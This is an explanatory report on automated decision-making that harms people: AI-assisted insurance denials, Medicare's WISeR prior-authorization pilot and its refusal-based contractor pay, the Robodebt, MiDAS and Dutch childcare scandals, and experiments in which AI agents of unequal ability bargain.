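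With a million members, that would still come to $60 million a year, enough for a company to take seriously. But the sum would not depend on how many denials were wrong, so the insurer would save nothing by issuing fewer wrong denials. It could avoid further liability by giving doctors more time with each file, which would help patients like Clemens. But it could perhaps also do so by rewriting the coverage document to mention software, which would not help them.

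### Costs that fall outside the contract

An insurer's contract is with its members, and generally only the parties to a contract and the people it was meant to benefit can sue for breach. Holly Hennessy made a hundred phone calls about her mother's nursing home, but the policy was her mother's. Lokken's estate can sue because it inherits his rights. Through the estate, his relatives could recover money owed to him, but probably not payment for the time they spent on his appeals. Any of their own savings they spent may also be harder to recover than his.

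A nursing home or hospital may have its own contract with the insurer, but that contract does not necessarily include a promise to members about who reviews their care. Some patients sign over their right to payment to the facility that treats them, and one of UnitedHealth's defences is that those patients cannot bring these claims. The facility might then be able to seek payment of the unpaid bill, but not compensation for the patient's injuries or for its staff's hours on paperwork.

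In a separate case about whether Cigna underpaid claims, a federal judge let patients proceed but ruled that the AMA and other physician organisations had no standing to sue, according to Henry's *Physicians can't proceed with Cigna class action, but patients can*.

The Lokken plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth, in its denial letters, directed some patients to government-funded Medicare for care that the company should have covered. If so, taxpayers, who are not parties to the insurance contract, paid part of the bill, and the members' contract claim would not recover that money for them.

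## Paying a reviewer out of what it refuses: Medicare's WISeR pilot

The patients suing over nH Predict had private Medicare Advantage plans. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely made doctors ask for approval in advance. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, began a pilot that extends prior authorization to 13 more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In each state, a private technology company reviews the requests using AI. The company earns a share of what Medicare saves on the requests it refuses, and nothing for approvals. CMS calls the pilot WISeR, for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, and plans to run it until the end of 2031.

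### How a request is reviewed

The services include steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, and skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the agency looked for costly, non-emergency services that had published coverage rules and seemed prone to waste or fraud. It tried to leave out any service where a delay could endanger the patient.

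Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor sends the request and the patient's records to the contractor, which should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician has to review every refusal. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the contractor's clinicians. A doctor can instead treat the patient without sending a request, but the contractor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. Medicare refuses the bill if the doctor does not send the records within 45 days.

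In WISeR, the contractor deploys the AI, and the doctor and patient are the counterparties. Outsiders know little about the software. Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told doctors that it had tuned its AI to find specific information in patients' charts, according to slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, says on its *WISeR Model* page that a licensed physician reviews every refusal.

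### The government's case

CMS cites an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is waste, meaning that it could be cut without harming anyone's care. A commission that advises Congress on Medicare estimates that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Traditional Medicare pays for each service separately, so doctors earn more by doing more. Unnecessary treatment can also injure people. CMS points to research linking as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse.

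Prior authorization has worked on a small scale in traditional Medicare. After CMS began requiring it for a few outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. When CMS required it for regular non-emergency ambulance trips, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

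Medicare's regular claims processors reviewed those requests and had no financial stake in the answer. CMS reimburses them for the cost of reviews, according to *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The earlier results therefore support prior authorization for some services, but they do not show what happens when a reviewer earns more by refusing requests.

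The savings may also be small at first. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the 13 services, and that rising prices explain much of the growth in spending. Prior authorization does not lower prices. CMS changed its nationwide payment rules for skin substitutes at the same time, so measuring WISeR's savings will require comparing the six states with the others.

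### What the payment rule rewards

For each refusal that counts, the contractor receives

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is what Medicare spent on average in that state over the previous year when it paid for the treatment and the services that usually go with it. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's regular processors already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. With a $1,000 benchmark, a 3% discount and a full quality score, the contractor earns $242.50 for a refusal.

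The contractor loses this payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if someone later wins a formal appeal. It receives only one payment however often it refuses the same request in that period. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that these rules encourage contractors to decide correctly the first time, because they bear the cost of every further review.

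Whether refusing valid requests is profitable depends on how many doctors persist. Suppose software approves requests for free and a clinician's review costs the contractor $40 (an invented figure), both for the first refusal and for each resubmission. The contractor refuses 100 valid requests for the $1,000 treatment. If doctors get half of them approved on a second try and give up on the rest, the contractor earns $12,125 and spends $6,000 on reviews. If doctors get 90 approved, it earns $2,425 and spends $7,600. Refusing valid requests is profitable as long as doctors get fewer than about 72% of the refusals overturned. For a $10,000 treatment, that limit rises to about 97%.

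Formal appeals do less to restrain the contractor than resubmissions do. Nobody can appeal the refusal of a request. The doctor has to warn the patient that Medicare will probably not pay, provide the treatment, bill Medicare and have the bill refused before anyone can appeal. Someone therefore has to risk the price of the treatment, which could be an implanted stimulator. In Medicare Advantage, where patients can appeal before treatment, they or their doctors contest only about one refusal in nine. Resubmitting a WISeR request is probably easier than such an appeal, but it still takes staff time.

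The contractor can also earn money on savings that Medicare never made. If a doctor waits more than 120 days and then gets the treatment approved, this counts as a new request under the guide, so the contractor apparently keeps its payment for the earlier refusal. The formula also does not subtract the cost of any treatment the patient receives instead, such as surgery in place of an injection.

The quality multiplier is meant to discourage wrong or late decisions, but a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained CMS's internal guide to the scores. The reduction applies to all of a contractor's payments, so with 1,000 correct refusals at $242.50 each, a 10% cut costs $24,250. Even after that cut, a contractor that added more than 111 wrongful refusals, none of them reversed, would take in more than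 one that made only the 1,000 correct refusals and kept its full score. CMS can also withhold payment entirely or end a contract, which would be a much stronger deterrent if contractors expected the agency to do it.

Medicare used contingent pay before WISeR. GAO notes that Medicare's recovery auditors keep a share of the overpayments they find. But they examine bills that Medicare has already paid, so the patient has had the treatment. A WISeR contractor usually decides before treatment, so a wrong refusal can leave the patient without it.

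### What the released records contain

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes those pages. CMS's letters to four of the six contractors followed in October, and *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson) summarises the letters and the replies.

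| State and contractor | What CMS objected to | The contractor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, Genzeon | On February 6, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Arizona, Zyter | By February 27, CMS had learned that no decision letters had gone to doctors or patients | Joined about a month after the others; the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
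| Ohio, Innovaccer | The online portal, due on January 5 and then on February 5, was still not working | None released |
| Washington, Virtix | On March 17, CMS cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None released |

Status reports from the first months also show that many answers took longer than three days and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

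A refusal rate above 50% is high compared with the 2024 rates of 7.7% in Medicare Advantage and 22.9% in traditional Medicare's older, narrower programme. Innovaccer told Ohio doctors in August that it was approving about 80% of cases. That figure must exclude the 22% of cases it dismissed without a medical review, for example because the service was not part of the pilot, and another 15% or so that were still waiting for records.

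None of these rates measures how many refusals were wrong, and CMS chose the 13 services because it expected many requests for them to be unjustified. But CMS doubted Virtix's decisions and asked whether the company was following the programme's guidance. EFF says the agency also required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan.

### How long patients waited

The most specific figures on delay come from a survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. US Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the pilot, published the results in April in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. She reported that procedures that once took about two weeks were taking four to eight, and that the hospitals had added staff and hours to deal with the requests.

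The report does not explain how the association chose the 16 hospitals, how many patients the hospitals counted, or whether they measured or estimated the waits. Its text gives four to eight weeks as the time to receive approval, but its table gives the same figure as the time to complete the procedure. Hospitals also lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, so they have a reason to describe the pilot unfavourably.

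A separate table in the report, from the University of Washington's medical system, compares waits of 15 to 20 days under WISeR with three days before it. The three-day figure may be a standard rather than a measured wait, because traditional Medicare did not generally require approval for these services before WISeR, and three days is the official deadline under WISeR.

CMS's own records of missed deadlines in several states, and of complaints about Virtix in particular, support the claim that waits became much longer. The survey is weaker evidence for the exact size of the increase, and it covers only one state in the pilot's first few months. It also can't show how many of the delayed procedures patients needed.

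Michael Edgerly is a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington whose doctor requested a steroid injection for his severe back pain. On March 4 he learned that the request had been refused under WISeR. The contractor, Virtix, approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house, and he could not get the injection even by offering to pay for it himself. If the approval followed a resubmission, as seems likely, Virtix earned nothing from the refusal. The payment rule would then have worked as CMS intended without preventing the delay.

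Patients can lose time even when their requests are approved. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who drives two and a half hours to a clinic for regular injections. In February he arrived and learned that he needed approval first. He had to come back about a month later, spending ten hours on the road for one injection. The clinic then asked him to make a third trip to fill in a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

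### AI, payment rule or poor administration

Most of the documented delay seems to result from poor administration. A missing decision letter holds up approved treatments as well as refused ones, and a contractor earns nothing by delaying a treatment it has approved.

Ohio is the clearest example. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. It would have earned nothing from those requests. Yet in March an Ohio provider reported waiting more than six weeks for a tracking number, which doctors need for billing and which comes from Medicare's own claims system. According to Healthcare Dive, the official turnaround time appears to leave out this wait. In Washington, the state's medical association told CMS that some practices could not get paid even with valid approvals (WSMA, 2026).

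Contractors mostly blame the problems on the rushed start, and the records support this explanation for the first months. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and from Innovaccer. The explanation is less convincing for later problems. In August, Innovaccer was still receiving 80 to 100 calls and messages each weekday, 70% of them about the status of a case. CMS's guide provides for exemptions from July 2026 for doctors with an approval rate of at least 90%, but Innovaccer does not expect to start them until early 2027. Until then, even Ohio doctors whose requests are almost always justified have to keep sending paperwork.

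The payment rule could explain some of the refusals, but the evidence does not yet show that it does. All six contractors work under the same 25% rate, so the rate alone can't explain why Virtix refused more than half of its requests while Innovaccer refused about a fifth. The two figures come from different states and months, and the companies use different staff and software. CMS pays every contractor this way, so the pilot has no flat-fee reviewers to compare them with. CMS already audits contractors' decisions for the quality score, and publishing the results would help show how often each contractor wrongly refuses requests.

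There is even less evidence about harm from the AI. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the software's accuracy or bias, and still describes the systems as largely unknown. A clinician should have reviewed Edgerly's refusal, but nobody outside the company can tell whether software recommended it, or how long the clinician spent on the file. If the software made clinicians more likely to refuse, a contractor would lose money by correcting the software unless doctors reversed most of the resulting mistakes.

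### Congress and the December deadline

GAO decided on May 12 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. CMS's parent, the health department, had argued that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance and that its models affect only those who volunteer. GAO replied that doctors in the six states cannot opt out. It found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the contractors, and that their technology and pay could affect which claims Medicare covers. GAO did not find that contractors were refusing valid claims, and considered the effect on decisions still unclear.

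On June 9, the Republican-majority House Appropriations Committee voted to end the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). Its spending bill would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. On July 16, the Senate voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up a Democratic resolution to repeal the pilot. The House bill then stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running.

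That law expires on December 11, 2026, according to Hanson, so opponents could add a ban to the next spending bill. If they fail, they may have a better chance after January 3, when Democrats take control of both chambers. CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions.

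## Automated debt and fraud claims that people must disprove

A benefits agency can use software to claim back money it has already paid, and leave the recipient to show that the claim is wrong. A recipient who doesn't respond to an accusation can end up with a debt, a penalty and smaller benefit payments, whereas someone who doesn't respond to an insurer's refusal goes without the treatment or the payment.

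Courts ordinarily place the *burden of proof*, the duty to supply evidence for a disputed claim, on whoever says a debt exists. Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each ran a system that in practice moved this burden to the people accused.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks. The tax office held separate figures supplied by employers, usually a single total for a year or a period of employment.

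Justice Murphy described the process in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Software divided the employer's income figure evenly among the fortnights, which officials called *income averaging*, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system sent the person a letter telling them to confirm or correct their income by a deadline. If they didn't reply, or couldn't explain the difference, the system treated them as having earned the averaged amount every fortnight and sent them a debt notice.

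Averaging gives wrong results when income is uneven. Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit (all sums in the account of Robodebt are in Australian dollars). For the remaining 13 fortnights she has no work, correctly reports earning nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Her employer still lists her as an employee and reports $26,000 for the whole year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified benefit rule, people can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar.

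| | Earnings per fortnight, first half | Earnings per fortnight, second half | Benefit due per fortnight, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $2,000 | $0 | $500 |
| What averaging assumes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $50 |

The system wrongly calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, when she owes nothing. A 10% penalty, which Robodebt could add automatically, brings the total to $6,435. Averaging also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but she claimed no benefit then, so this error does not reduce the debt.

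Nobody can tell from the two sets of figures whether she was honest. Someone who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight, claimed the same benefit in the second half of the year and reported no earnings would have identical records, and would really owe $5,850. Telling the two people apart requires payslips or similar records.

### Who had to find the payslips

Before Robodebt, officials manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. According to the part of the royal commission's report reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), an officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific pay information.

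The royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that Robodebt reversed these roles. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes the commission's comparison of the old and new methods. Officers had previously used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that it reflected their actual income. Under Robodebt, the employer's annual figure was enough to create a debt unless the recipient supplied details to contradict it. The system also went back about five years. The commission criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of expecting people to establish their earnings from so long ago when nobody had warned them that they might need to.

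Officials defended averaging as the best available evidence, and said they used it only when people had not provided information when given the chance. This defence has some merit for recent work, because a person usually knows their own hours better than an official does. But an employer is more likely than a former employee to have payslips from a job that ended four years ago, and the department had the legal power to demand them. Demanding them would have taken staff time on each case, and the commission found that cutting human involvement was critical to the predicted savings.

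A missing reply was also weak evidence of guilt. Some recipients could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The letters did uncover real overpayments. Of the about 648,000 people in the class action that Murphy was considering, roughly 202,000 had debts that officials eventually assessed largely from payslips, bank statements and other information the recipients provided. Murphy thought these people were likely to lose at trial. A discrepancy was therefore often a good reason to ask a question, but a poor reason to issue a debt, as the department could have learned from its own pilot. The commission calculated from the pilot's results that about 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

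### Why it lasted four years

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with social security law. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that hears benefit disputes had rejected it in about 29 decisions. The department neither stopped averaging nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question for everyone. Each defeat cancelled one person's debt but left the system running. An organisation can tolerate such defeats indefinitely if few people contest its decisions.

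Managers also had little reason to look for mistakes, because a false debt counted towards savings until somebody overturned it. The royal commission found that managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved.

Officials' deception also delayed the system's correction. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they prepared the proposal for ministers. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. Cheap software made it possible to accuse people en masse, but it doesn't explain why officials concealed the legal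 problem.

The government conceded a test case in November 2019 and began refunds the following July.

### What the government paid back

The settlement that Murphy approved in 2021 added $112 million to the refunds, mainly in place of interest on the money the government had held. More than half of the recipients got less than $300, and a quarter got less than $50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

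Documents published by the royal commission then supported a more serious claim, that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. The government agreed to pay up to another $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. Justice Beach approved the settlement in June 2026, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). People can generally receive $1,750 without supplying evidence if the government took money from them on an averaged debt, but they have to document their losses to get more. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed materially to the death.

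About 125,000 people registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Even if all of them were among the 433,000 with unlawful debts, more than two-thirds of that group did not register. Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individually assessed ones by the end of July 2028. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gives an earlier date, the end of 2026.

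SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money the government was never entitled to. The settlements total $660.5 million, and Money magazine lists a further $971 million in costs among government agencies. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

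### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases automatically. An accusation of fraud is more serious than a demand to repay an overpayment because it alleges that the person lied. State law then allowed penalties of up to four times the disputed benefits, in addition to repayment, so a person accused of fraudulently obtaining $1,000 could owe $5,000. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large fines automatically.

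Michigan acknowledged that 93% of the fraud findings its system made without human review were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The same report says the state had so far confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000 (about 40%). This share is lower because the 50,000 included cases that a person had helped to decide, and the state had not finished checking them. The 93% is much better evidence of error than an insurer's overturn rate, because the state reviewed its own findings instead of waiting for people to appeal. The University of Michigan (2024) later put the number of people wrongly accused between 2013 and 2015 at about 40,000.

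The system also searched six years of earlier claims, some from 2007. Accused people, like Robodebt recipients, therefore had to reconstruct old earnings from records they might no longer have.

Claimants sued in 2015. The state denied owing them damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022, according to Michigan Public (2022). It then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The lawyers' list of eligible people had only about 8,100 names, according to the AI Incident Database, partly because the settlement covered only those who had assets seized on or after March 9, 2015. The average payment would be about $2,470 before legal fees.

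The agency had separately announced $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*. Democrats in the state legislature objected that refunds would not make up for the cars, homes and credit that families had lost in the meantime. A family that missed its mortgage payments may have lost far more than a refund returns.

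### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and later checked what they had spent. Parents had to cover part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, or had made some other small paperwork mistake, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who received €12,000 and could not document the last €200 of their own contribution might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019.

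From 2013 the authority also used a model that scored applications for the risk of error. The authority trained it on earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data.

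It is hard to say how much of the damage the model caused. Many families came under suspicion through fraud investigations into their childcare agencies instead. The model affected whom officials checked, but the repayment rule turned small faults into ruinous debts. An unbiased model would have spread those debts more evenly among nationalities without making them smaller.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. It had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Parents with larger losses needed a further assessment, which has taken years for many of them.

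### Why cheaper accusations catch more innocent people

Suppose an officer's review costs $500 and a real overpayment averages $2,000. The agency recovers its costs only if at least one review in four finds an overpayment, so it has reason to choose files carefully. If software cuts the cost of a review to $5, one in 400 is enough. The agency can then accuse 399 innocent people to find one who owes money and still break even, as long as it ignores the time the innocent people spend defending themselves.

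The agency can cover its costs without finding a single real overpayment if some innocent people pay. If each accusation costs $5, the agency breaks even when one innocent person in 400 pays a false $2,000 debt. These figures are invented, but Robodebt also extended checks to many more cases than manual review had covered. Its designers identified 866,857 discrepancies over three financial years, about 14 times as many per year as officers used to review. The royal commission thought that manual reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments in those years, so the additional files would have been less likely to contain one.

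Robodebt and MiDAS used rules that people had written, not machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from examples. They are still relevant to AI because much of the harm came from what the agencies did with the results. The agencies accused people without checking, and the Australian agency assigned a debt to anyone who did not answer. An agency that replaced averaging with a learned model but kept the rest of the process would still create false debts, though it might create fewer.

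Better data could help more than a better model. If employers reported pay for each fortnight, an agency would not need to guess when someone earned it and the recipient would not have to search for payslips, so automation would save both of them work.

A learned model can also make a mistake harder to find. Once people knew how averaging worked, they could see the error with a calculator, and tribunal members saw it repeatedly. A Dutch parent who knew only that their application had a high risk score would not have known what to dispute.

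### When the accuser has the powers of a state

The Australian government could collect a debt without first suing and proving it, as a private company usually must before it can take money from a former customer's bank account. It gave people still on benefits 28 days to arrange repayment, then automatically reduced their payments. For former recipients, it could take tax refunds or money from bank accounts, and it generated most of the necessary notices automatically. Some people also faced the threat of an order forbidding them to leave the country. Recipients could not switch to a competing benefits agency, so the government did not face the risk of losing customers that restrains some companies.

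Governments face some kinds of scrutiny that companies can often avoid. The royal commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they agreed to the first settlement in November 2020. The patients suing UnitedHealth must persuade a judge to order the release of comparable records.

But a government can also ask its parliament to change the rules. In 2016 Australia abolished the six-year limit on legal proceedings to recover benefit debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended restoring it, and saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. Old debts are common. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes another unlawful method of calculating income, which affected almost three million Australians and debts worth $4.31 billion. According to the government, the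 median debt was $330 and the average debt was 19 years old. Few people keep payslips that long or would hire a lawyer to dispute a $330 debt.

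## Bargaining between AI agents of unequal ability

People who have their own AI agent no longer need to read every letter and write every reply, which removes much of the extra work. But if the other side's agent bargains better, they may pay more or receive less than they would have with an equally good agent, and they may never find out.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 employees of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let AI agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting the employees.

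Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants did not know how the markets differed. Deals were honoured in only one market, which was all-Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to hand over the goods.

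Every market offered the same belongings, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. On average, an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through an Opus agent and $38 through a Haiku agent.

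The price estimates are based on completed deals, and Anthropic warns that they may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding promising trades. Its comparison of average sale prices needs more caution. Opus agents received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 from the same-item comparison, so part of it probably reflects which items were sold.

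Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and sold for more mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who gave this instruction did not pay less. Participants chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, which Anthropic assigned at random. The finding also conflicts somewhat with an experiment by Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote the prompts for agents that bargained for them. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), those agents' results varied more than the results of people who bargained directly, which suggests that the instructions mattered.

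### What the participants noticed

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets, still without naming the models, and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the trades Opus had made for them and 11 preferred the trades Haiku had made.

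The survey was too small to establish Anthropic's conclusion that participants could not perceive the inequality. Seventeen out of 28 is 61%, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be between about 40% and 80%. A larger survey might have found a clear preference for Opus.

The losses were also easy to overlook. The average participant made five or six deals per market and lost about $2.50 on each, or roughly $14 in total. Losing a similar percentage on a car would matter more to people, but it may be no easier to detect. A car buyer sees only one price, while the participants could look at four versions of the same week.

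The participants were all volunteers who worked together, and one asked his agent to be "nice and not a haggler". No business was trying to profit from them, and the same developer made both models. The experiment also shows why people might accept a weak agent. In return for a ten-minute interview, participants got rid of unwanted things and found new ones, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. An owner who would never have advertised a broken bike is better off selling it for $38 through Haiku than not selling it.

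### Weak buyers and weak sellers

Simulated sales suggest that a weak agent's financial cost to its user depends on whether it is buying or selling. For *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compiled a set of 100 real products, from electronics to vehicles and homes, and tested nine language models on 50 of them. Both agents received the retail price. The seller's agent also received an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent received a budget ranging from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. They could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

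Zhu and colleagues measured the financial cost of using a weaker negotiator. They first had DeepSeek-R1, one of the better negotiators, play both roles, then replaced it on one side with a weaker model. They compared prices in the 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal.

| Weaker model | Extra it paid as buyer | Revenue it lost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
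| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

Paying 2% more is significant because the discounts were small. DeepSeek-R1 obtained an average discount of only 6.1%, and GPT-3.5 obtained 3.0%, so the buyer with the weaker agent lost about half of what there was to gain from bargaining. The average payment was about $1.4 million because the products included real estate, so the percentages in the table mostly describe expensive property. If the pattern holds for ordinary goods, people would lose most when they sell to a company with a better agent, as when they trade in a used car.

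Some agents also made mistakes that would hurt their users against any opponent. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while six of the nine models stayed below 3%. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so users with the least money were most at risk. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within budget, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Some agents revealed their budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price. Others kept haggling until the rounds ran out, even after the seller had named a final price.

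Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested three levels of model from each of three developers. The lowest level, made up of older models, accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle level did so in 0.6%, and the developers' best models almost never did. But a model that avoids such contracts may still get a poor share of the profit.

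### Why the stronger model does not always win

Liang and Xu simulated a buyer and a supplier who had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether customer demand would be high or low. Across 9,840 negotiations, they measured how the two sides divided the *surplus*, the total profit that a deal creates.

Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one took the larger share of the surplus whether it was buying or selling. GPT-5.2 took 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini took only 35.2% when the roles were reversed. That difference of 17 percentage points is consistent with Project Deal, which also compared a larger and a smaller model from one developer.

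The pattern did not hold between developers. Qwen3-Max was the best of the Alibaba models that Liang and Xu tested, and two copies of it bargaining with each other realised almost all the available profit. But as a seller against the best models from OpenAI and Google, it kept 27.3% of the surplus. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, against the other developers' best models, kept 47.9% as a seller and 66.7% as a buyer. Swapping which developer's model sold and which bought changed the division by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Someone choosing an agent therefore cannot rely on a general ranking of models. Liang and Xu tested no Claude models, so their results do not contradict Anthropic's experiment, but they do limit how far one can generalise from it.

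Patience had a larger effect than the choice of model. The prompt gave both agents the rate at which each side's profit would shrink with every extra round. In contests between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when delay hurt the buyer more to about 67% when it hurt the seller more. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in buyers' shares in the main experiment, although that was only about 15% of all the variation. So a seller who needs the money this week is likely to do badly even with an excellent agent, at least if the other side knows about the urgency.

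Agents that settle quickly can also accept worse deals. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds and scored 0.55 on a measure of surplus. GLM 5.1 took about five rounds and scored at least 0.75.

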